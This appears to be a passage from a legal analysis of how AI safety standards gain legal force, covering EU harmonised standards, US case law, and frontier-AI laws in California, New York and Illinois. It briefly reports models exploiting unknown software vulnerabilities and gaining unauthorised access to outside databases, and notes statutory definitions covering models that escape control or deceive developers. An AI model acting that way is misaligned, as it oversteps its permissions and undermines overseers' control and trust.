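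### Harmonised standards in the European Union

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European procedure begins when the Commission asks one or more of three standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to draft a standard. They can refuse, but if they accept, a committee of experts writes the draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the text against its request and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which starts the presumption of conformity.

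Article 40 of the AI Act applies this system to general-purpose models as well as to high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. The presumption covers only the duties that the standard covers. A developer that followed a harmonised hacking test could rely on it for its duty to evaluate cyber risk, but not for its duty to evaluate whether the model helps people make biological weapons. As in the United States, a new edition of a standard has no special effect until a public authority adopts it, which in the EU requires a new citation. Unlike an American developer, a European one may use the new edition at once if it can show that the results satisfy the Act.

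Article 41 lets the Commission write technical requirements itself, called common specifications, by implementing act. It can do this if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline, or deliver a text that does not comply with the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. It must also have cited no harmonised standard on the subject and expect none within a reasonable time. A developer that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity. One that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, which makes common specifications closer to ordinary regulation than harmonised standards are.

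In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The EU legislature has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

The 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice currently serves in place of a standard for them. A related international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risk. NIST has drafted voluntary guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. Neither document contains a pass mark like the limit of 40, and a company can earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 without testing whether its model can attack a hospital. The European system therefore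 has a procedure for giving standards legal force, but so far no suitable standard for frontier models.

### Whether a standard becomes part of the law

*James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) was the first case in which the EU's Court of Justice clearly answered whether technical standards gain legal force from the laws that refer to them. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells, and cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard, which reproduced a European harmonised standard. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard.

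The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". It noted that the Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and decides whether to publish the reference. But it held that the standard did not bind the Irish court on how to prove a breach of the contract. The presumption that compliant stone was fit for use also did not determine whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law. A developer whose model scored 37 on a harmonised hacking test could therefore rely on the presumption against the regulator and still lose a contract claim from a bank that had bought the model.

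*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) is probably the most instructive case for AI testing, because it concerned a test method that understated the danger. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. Cigarette filters have tiny holes that let in air. A smoking machine leaves the holes open, while a smoker's lips and fingers cover many of them, so people inhale more than the machine records. A Dutch foundation for preventing smoking among young people asked the authorities to enforce the limits using measurements taken under realistic conditions. Its argument closely resembles the complaint that an evaluator gave a model one attempt at each task when criminals will give it a thousand.

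The Court upheld the directive's reference to the ISO methods even though the EU had never published their text. But it held that the methods could not bind the general public without publication in the Official Journal, although they could bind companies that had access to the official text through their national standards bodies. If the methods were not enforceable against the foundation, the Dutch court would have to decide what other way of measuring emissions satisfied the directive. The price and secrecy of a test can therefore affect whom it binds. A group that sued over a dangerous model might not be bound by an official test that it had no way to read, while the developer still would be.

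In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission* (2024), the Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give two nonprofit groups four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had withheld them to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell copies. The Court found an overriding public interest in letting people read harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. It did not rule that the standards had lost their copyright.

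US courts have reached a similar practical result through copyright law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), three standards bodies sued the same nonprofit for posting their standards online. The D.C. Circuit held that noncommercial posting of standards that agencies had incorporated into law was fair use. The court gave weight to the public's interest in knowing the law and noted that the bodies had produced little evidence of lost sales. The ruling does not require standards bodies or agencies to provide copies.

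OMB asks agencies only to consider what a copy of the standard costs, whether the standards body will offer free read-only access during the comment period, and whether it can supply a plain summary. An agency may still use a standard that does badly on one of these factors. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended this approach in 2011, and its *Incorporation By Reference* notes that OMB adopted it.

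These cases strengthen the claim that a law can turn a private document into law, but they also make private standards harder to produce. If courts treat a standard as law, they will expect it to be public and carefully reviewed. Public access could reduce the sales of copies that fund much of standards bodies' work, and careful review will take away some of the speed that made standards attractive. The *James Elliott* ruling gave the Commission reason to check each text more closely before citing it, and European industry has complained of the resulting delays.

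### Private bodies as lawmakers

Critics object that this system lets unelected people make law. The objection is old in the United States. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers, together with the miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court was especially troubled that the producers could impose terms on their competitors. The same worry arises if the largest AI developers supply most of the experts on a standards committee and choose a test that only a company with thousands of engineers can run.

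*Texas v. Rettig* (2021) shows how far an agency can go in relying on private standards. States pay private insurers to run parts of Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and the federal health department must approve the contracts. A regulation required an actuary to certify the payment rates according to the standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private body. In 2015 the Board published a standard that made actuaries include insurers' taxes and fees in the rates, so the states had to cover a fee that Congress had placed on the insurers. Texas and five other states sued, and a trial judge agreed that the department had unlawfully delegated its power to the Board.

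The Fifth Circuit reversed, reasoning that an agency may reasonably condition approval on a private body's certificate if the agency keeps the final decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, but Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote that the case raised an important constitutional question. The regulation required actuaries to follow whatever standards the Board had established, rather than a fixed text, so the Board's new standard took effect without another rulemaking. An AI regulator could do the same by requiring a certificate from a professional evaluator who follows the profession's current standards. That would solve the problem of the three-month benchmark, but it would be the form of reference most open to constitutional challenge.

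In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a private delegation challenge by six votes to three. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone companies to subsidise service in rural areas, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit forecasts the programme's needs each quarter, and the FCC uses the forecast to set the telephone companies' contributions. The challengers said that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. Justice Kagan wrote that the nonprofit advised the FCC and worked under its rules, while the FCC made the decisions.

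Together the two rulings allow an AI regulator to take its tasks, and even its scores, from a private evaluator if it can reject them and remains responsible for the result. The Court of Justice relied on a similar idea in *James Elliott* when it stressed the Commission's control over harmonised standards. Such control may be weak in practice, however, because an agency with no evaluators of its own could hardly tell a good hacking test from a bad one and would probably approve whatever the standards body sent. The courts in these cases looked mainly at whether the agency could refuse, and would be unlikely to strike down a scheme because the agency seldom did.

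### Private certification of frontier developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, AI policy writer Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving private bodies a larger role. The government would authorise and oversee several of these bodies, each with its own technical standards, and developers could choose to join one. If the body confirmed that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the law would protect that developer from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models.

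Ball thinks ordinary regulators and standards bodies would adapt too slowly. He also thinks legal certification should apply to companies rather than individual models, since developers update their models almost weekly. This approach would remove much of the difficulty with fixed editions, because a certifier could change its tests at any time and a certificate would cover the company's general practices. Competition between certifiers would reveal which methods worked.

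The scheme could also reward lenient certifiers. If one certifier set the limit at 40 tasks and another at 60, a developer whose model solved 52 would have reason to choose the second. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. A more basic problem is that the scheme is voluntary only for the developer. If criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would lose its claim against the developer, although it had never agreed to the certifier's standard. This gives a private certifier power over people outside the industry, so real government oversight matters more than it would for an ordinary quality mark.

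### SB 813 and AB 1405

California came close to enacting a version of this idea in SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, an organisation where Ball held a fellowship when he wrote the paper. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reduced the legal benefit of certification by a private body. At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated the hospital's claim by producing its certificate. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature then removed the presumption too.

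By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for public standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a seven-member state commission would have published minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for exceeding it, and reviewed both every year. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards before the final vote.

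California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. It may accept payment from the developer it audits, but not payment that depends on the result. Once designated, it must report every year on its standards, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

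The statute does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and it creates no liability solely for failing to follow a standard. Its main legal effect is on evidence in lawsuits over harm from AI systems, where an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital's lawsuit, the developer could tell the jury that it had passed the 100-task test, and the hospital could reply that the test was poor. A court would probably have admitted that evidence under ordinary negligence law anyway, so the provision mostly confirms existing practice.

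It is also unclear which standards it covers. The agency no longer writes standards for models, but it must "identify and consider" existing ones when it draws up criteria for auditors. GovBuddy's text does not specify whether a benchmark considered for that purpose counts as "identified" in a lawsuit. The agency could resolve this by publishing a list, but the statute contains no exemption from California's strict rulemaking procedure, so a list with general legal effect might need to go through that procedure.

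AB 1405, signed the same day, gives private standards more force. As printed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 it bars anyone from conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" suited to the model, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An auditor that breaks this duty can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General.

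The duty falls on the auditor but could affect the developer indirectly. If another law required a developer to undergo an audit, and the profession had settled on the 100-task test, a registered auditor could not easily omit it. Because the statute names no edition, the auditor's duty would change with industry practice. For now, the qualification about availability may excuse auditors from much of this duty, since the field has few settled standards. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

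AB 1405 goes further for accountants, letting licensed accountants meet its independence requirements by complying with professional standards that include the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private association. Complying with these standards also satisfies the requirements for the contents of the audit report, if the report covers the required subjects. The statute again names no edition, so the association can change what the law requires of its own profession by revising its standards.

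State law, not the federal limits on delegation, decides whether a state legislature may do this. California's courts ask whether the legislature made the basic policy choice and provided some protection against abuse. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a proposed ordinance that tied firefighters' pay in one city to pay in Los Angeles. One protection was that Los Angeles had to pay the same rates, so it had no reason to inflate them. Accountants have less reason for restraint, because an easy standard would bring them more audits. But the legislature kept some control by requiring independence in the statute and leaving discipline to the state's accountancy board, so a court would probably uphold the provision.

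### An ordinary rule and a technical standard compared

Most of the differences arise before the standard gains legal force. Once an agency or the Commission has adopted it, a challenger generally has to contest the adoption rather than sue the engineers who wrote the test.

| | Ordinary US rule | Standard incorporated into a US rule | EU harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Agency | Usually a private standards body | European standards body, at the Commission's request |
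| Procedure | Notice and comment | The body's own process, then notice and comment on the rule that adopts the standard | Expert drafting and a vote by national bodies, then assessment by the Commission |
| Publication | Full text in the Federal Register | Reference in the Federal Register, with a copy on file at its office | Reference in the Official Journal |
| Price of access | Free | Often a fee for an official copy, though some bodies offer free read-only access | Often a fee, though the public can request access from the Commission |
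| Revision | Agency amends the rule | New edition binds only after the agency amends the rule | New edition carries the presumption only after the Commission cites it |
| Route of challenge | Suit against the agency | Suit against the agency over the adopting rule, or a petition to update it | Objection by a member state or the European Parliament, or a national court's reference to the Court of Justice |

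## The view that the law should hold developers to their own published standards

No standards body has yet produced a suitable test for frontier models that a law could refer to. On this view, legislatures don't need to wait for one. They can require each developer to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. They can also penalise a developer that breaks or misdescribes its own framework. Suppose a developer writes that it will add safeguards to any model that solves more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks. If it releases a model that solved 52 without adding safeguards, the state can fine it, even though no official chose the tasks or the limit.

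This approach avoids some of the disputes over informal standards. No agency set the limit of 40, so nobody can object that an agency skipped notice and comment. The developer can hardly call the test unrealistic or claim that it had no warning, because it wrote the test. Each framework binds only the company that wrote it, so the largest developers also gain no power over their competitors. The Supreme Court worried about coal producers having that kind of power in *Carter Coal*.

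Supporters add that developers understand their own models better than any regulator does. Singer and colleagues call California's version "trust but verify" because companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this model in state legislation, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

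### California's SB 53

A California legislative committee described an early draft of SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

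A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. The first is how the developer uses national and international standards and industry best practices. The framework must also cover how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards when a model reaches one, reviews the results before release, uses outside evaluators, and decides when to update the document. The remaining subjects are the security of unreleased models, incident response, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

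SB 53 requires developers to describe each subject but doesn't prescribe what they say about it. A developer that uses no outside evaluators could presumably say so.

The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 limits to the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which criminals directed a model step by step to shut down a hospital's computers would probably fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. A developer could therefore leave ordinary criminal hacking out of its framework without breaking the law.

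When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A large developer violates SB 53 if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document that meets the statute's terms;
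- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with at least 3 per cent under the EU's AI Act. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a developer that skips a promised test on three models has committed one violation or three. The penalty section also names only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but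 it faces no civil penalty under that section if it does not. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can separately sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a violation or a serious danger.

California used this method before in its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which requires operators of websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. An operator breaks that law only if it departs from its policy knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. SB 53 sets no such condition for failing to follow a framework, so on its face a developer could be liable for an innocent mistake, although the Attorney General would probably seek a small penalty.

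State officials have little power to change the standard. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make rules, but the legislature removed that power, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. It must consider international standards and align with a federal definition where that fits the statute's purposes. Only the legislature can change the 10²⁶ threshold.

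Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal rules or guidance as equivalent, but only for incident reports. Once a developer declares to the Office that it will follow the federal document for those reports, failing to follow it violates the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to follow SB 53 closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which contains the amended text, repeats California's ten subjects but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has happened.

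The more important difference is that New York has a regulator with power to make rules. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the Act and can consider further reporting and publication requirements (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office could plausibly require a framework to state the number of attempts per task and a numerical limit, since the statute demands detail. It would struggle to justify a rule setting that limit at 40, because the Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

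New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its test results. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

Illinois' SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The Act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers' framework and audit duties start a year later.

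Tam describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits. The auditor therefore compares the developer's conduct with the Act's requirements and the framework the developer wrote under the Act. If the framework sets a limit of 60 tasks and the model solves 52, the auditor can report that the developer complied, even if most experts would consider 60 too high. The audit still adds a yearly search for breaches by an outsider with access to the company, which California lacks. An Attorney General without inspectors may never learn that a developer skipped a test. California's 2026 laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, don't require a developer to hire one.

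| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Mandatory independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties |
| Agency's role | Recommends new definitions; can recognise federal reporting standards | Can make rules to implement the Act | Runs incident reporting and issues guidance |
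| Private suits for civil penalties | No | No | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard because developers operate their models across the country. That is accurate for the documents the laws require, but two developers can satisfy all three states with documents that set different tests and limits.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, appeared in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect. It is meant to guide officials through choices the statute leaves open, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents, so it is a better source on SB 53's gaps than on whether the law has made models safer. One of its 13 writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic,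 and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all of which have a stake in these choices.

Singer and colleagues found that once-hypothetical risks were now documented, including cases where models had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, but insist that the law should not be "the final chapter". Among other changes, they want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

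Under SB 53, loss of control of a model or theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into a company's database and hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk or had already caused catastrophic harm.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of all three states and reaches a similar conclusion, although its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, usually favours light regulation. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the "right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The two reports differ mostly in emphasis. The Carnegie report specifies what California should strengthen next, including its capacity to evaluate models, whereas Bailey stresses the advantage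 of not prescribing too much now.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must report on disclosures from employees. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. The two official reports may show the public how often things went wrong, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a particular developer broke its framework.

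### Deception, contract and negligence

A safety framework can also have legal consequences where no statute requires one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that advertised a safety test and never ran it. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. "We take cyber risk seriously" would probably be too vague, but investigators could check a claim like "we give every model ten attempts at each task."

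The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, and the company faces penalties for violating it. Facebook agreed to an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. The FTC could also use this process to enforce voluntary promises to the government, if companies also made them to the public. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes one set of such promises, which the White House released with leading AI companies, as a path towards self-regulation.

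Contracts give customers a more direct remedy. A published framework is not normally a contract with its readers, but a bank could insist on a clause requiring the developer to follow it. If the developer later raised its limit from 40 to 60, a clause naming the March 2027 edition would preserve the limit of 40, while one referring to the framework "as updated" would probably let the developer apply the new limit. Tam advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. The hospital in the earlier example has no contract with the developer, so it would have to rely on negligence law.

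A developer's framework is useful evidence in a negligence case, but it doesn't set the standard of care. US courts often let a jury see a company's internal safety rules. They generally refuse to treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for promising more than the law requires.

SB 53 may strengthen the hospital's case, because a developer that violates its own framework also violates the statute. California courts presume negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute causes the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent and the victim is someone it meant to protect. The developer would reply that the legislature let only the Attorney General seek the penalty and never chose the limit of 40. SB 53 expressly preserves other legal rights and remedies but does not settle this argument. The presumption would also help the hospital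 little if the attack fell outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the federal appeals court in New York, is the classic authority for holding a company liable even if it followed industry practice. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and available device.

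By the same reasoning, a developer that allowed one attempt per task could not defend itself just by showing that its competitors did the same. The hospital could argue that ten attempts would have cost little and revealed the danger. It would still have to prove that a careful developer would have acted on the result and that doing so would have prevented the attack. If competitors had allowed ten attempts, their published frameworks would be good evidence for the hospital.

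A legislature can also make a published framework protect the developer that wrote it. Illinois' SB 3444, as introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. According to the bill's synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would count as meeting the publication requirements if it agreed to be bound by EU safety requirements or made a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Under such a law, the argument from *The T.J. Hooper* would fail unless the hospital could prove recklessness.

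### Weak, vague and changing frameworks

A developer that writes its own standard can set a limit it expects to stay under. If it thinks its next model will solve about 50 tasks, it can set the limit at 60. It can also avoid numbers and promise "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" hacking ability, and the Attorney General would then find it very hard to prove a breach.

SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. A developer that commits to ten attempts and a limit of 40 gives the Attorney General two specific promises to enforce, while a competitor with vaguer commitments takes less legal risk. In *Wages*, the FDA benefited similarly from its noncommittal guidance.

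The easiest way for a developer to avoid being held to its published standard is to amend it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let a developer publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, and neither requires the justification to be a good one. Suppose a developer's framework sets a limit of 40 solved tasks and its new model solves 52. The developer raises the limit to 60 on 1 March, releases the model on 2 March and publishes the change on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the developer must comply with the framework on its website, so the old limit still applied on 2 March. The developer would reply that the 30-day period makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication. A cautious developer could avoid this dispute by publishing the new limit on the day it adopts it.

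Defenders of this approach answer that publication makes all of this visible. The developer has to summarise its test results when it releases the model, so critics can compare the score of 52 with both limits. A false explanation would be a violation. Customers, insurers and juries can draw their own conclusions when a developer raises a limit the day before a release. The Attorney General can also argue that a framework that doesn't really explain its thresholds is not a "compliant document". In New York, the regulator could define how much detail a framework needs.

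This answer is reasonable for vague frameworks, at least where a regulator can demand detail. It is much weaker for a framework that is clear but too lenient. Publicity may embarrass the developer, but all three state laws allow it to keep its limit of 60.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, has since moved away from relying on developers' own standards. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from a group of experts under which the state, not companies, would set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the proposals would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations do not change what SB 53 requires.

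### A federal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes to keep developers' frameworks but give the federal government the power to reject weak ones. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to address five kinds of risk:

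- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive hacking;
- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control and other dangers from autonomous models.

For each risk, the developer would explain its tests and why they were sufficient, set thresholds for action and state when it would notify the government. A regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, using developers' commitments, government analysis and independent research. Complying with the federal rules would satisfy state requirements that were no stricter, but states could set stricter ones. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

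ARI distinguishes two checks that the state laws do not clearly separate. In a compliance check, an examiner asks whether the developer followed its framework, and in an adequacy check, the government asks whether the framework was good enough. Suppose a developer's framework sets a limit of 60 tasks and its model solves 52. The developer passes the compliance check, but fails the adequacy check if the federal minimum requires action above 40. ARI would eventually let accredited private auditors help with compliance checks, but would never let the government delegate decisions about adequacy.

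Federal meat inspection already combines company plans with government minimums. Each plant writes its own hazard plan and sets its own limits, such as a cooking temperature, but it must design those limits to meet any applicable federal standard. ARI's version would be harder to run because scientists can measure bacteria in meat far more reliably than they can measure a model's ability to attack a hospital.

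The proposal also brings back the problem this approach was supposed to avoid, because an agency would again have to decide what counts as safe. ARI expects developers to contribute evidence but leaves the decision to the regulator. For dangers that arise between updates, the proposal would allow emergency orders to halt development or withdraw a model. The orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

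ARI's rule that the minimum can never fall deals directly with developers that weaken their promises. The rule would still allow a technical requirement to loosen if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. That exception could be hard to apply when tests change. If the regulator replaced the 100 tasks with harder ones, someone would have to decide whether a limit of 25 on the new test was as safe as 40 on the old one. Developers might also promise less if they expected the regulator to make their best commitments the legal minimum for everyone, although a developer that was already ahead might welcome the burden on its competitors.

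## Whether a court will hear a challenge to an informal or secret standard

The five views matter in practice only if a court will hear the dispute. In the United States, people who object to a federal standard normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside agency action that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's power or skips a required procedure. The challenger must first show that the case belongs in court. An informal standard can escape review at this stage even if it is badly reasoned, and a secret one may escape because nobody can describe it to the judge.

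### Final agency action

The Act allows a suit only against "final agency action", unless another statute provides for review. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The Fish and Wildlife Service had advised another agency that an irrigation project in Oregon and California threatened two species of fish, and that keeping more water in certain reservoirs would protect them. Ranchers and irrigation districts who stood to lose water sued. The government replied that the Service had only given advice.

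The Court held that an agency's action is final if the agency has finished deciding and the result determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The advice met this test because the other agency, though technically free to ignore it, would then lose its legal protection if the project harmed the fish.

In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the test to a finding about a single property. Three companies wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps formally determined that their land contained wetlands protected by the Clean Water Act. The determination ordered no one to do anything, but the opposite finding would have protected the companies from government enforcement for five years. The Court held that losing this protection was a legal consequence. The companies could challenge the determination in court without first digging and risking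 fines of up to $37,500 a day.

If a regulator promised not to act against any model that solved 40 tasks or fewer, *Hawkes* would help a developer challenge a formal finding that its model had solved 52, because the finding would deny the developer that protection. The precedent is less useful against a designation under Executive Order 14409, because a covered frontier model formally needs no licence and its developer has no new duties. A court following *National Mining* would probably say that pressure to cooperate is not a legal consequence.

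### Decisions made in the White House

The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" under the Act. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress after the Commerce Secretary assigned overseas federal employees to their home states in the 1990 census. The Court found that the Secretary's report was not final, because the President could have changed the figures before sending them to Congress. The President's decision was final, but the Act did not cover it. Massachusetts could still argue that the decision was unconstitutional, but it lost that argument.

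The NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department are all agencies, so their final decisions can be challenged. It is less clear whether a developer could challenge a decision by an office inside the White House, because courts generally ask whether the office has authority of its own or only advises the President. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported critics' worry that the executive branch could alter or mute the testing centre's findings. A developer could also find it harder to sue if the centre supplied the score and the President decided what to do about it, because the score might not be final and the decision might not be an agency's.

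### Standing, ripeness and the time limit

A challenger also needs standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it must have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could probably remedy. A developer whose model a regulator has refused will usually qualify. A customer must also show that the developer would supply the model if the court ruled against the government. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge a decision allowing California's emission rules for cars. The rules bound only carmakers, but fuel sales would probably rise without the rules. A group that merely thinks a limit of 40 is too lax would have a much weaker claim to standing.

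The dispute must also be ripe, or ready for a court to decide. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before anyone enforced it, because the question was purely legal and waiting would force them either to reprint their labels or to risk prosecution. On the same day, the Court refused to hear cosmetics makers' challenge to a factory inspection rule because its effect depended on how officials used it. A rule that bars every model above 40 tasks resembles the labelling rule, while a memo under which such models "will ordinarily be refused" resembles the inspection rule, at least until reviewers start refusing them.

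The filing deadline is seldom the main obstacle. Most suits under the Act must be filed within six years, and in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the challenger. A North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. An AI company founded in 2035 could likewise challenge a limit set in 2027, unless Congress had set a deadline that ran from the date of the rule, as it has for several agencies.

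### The export order of June 2026

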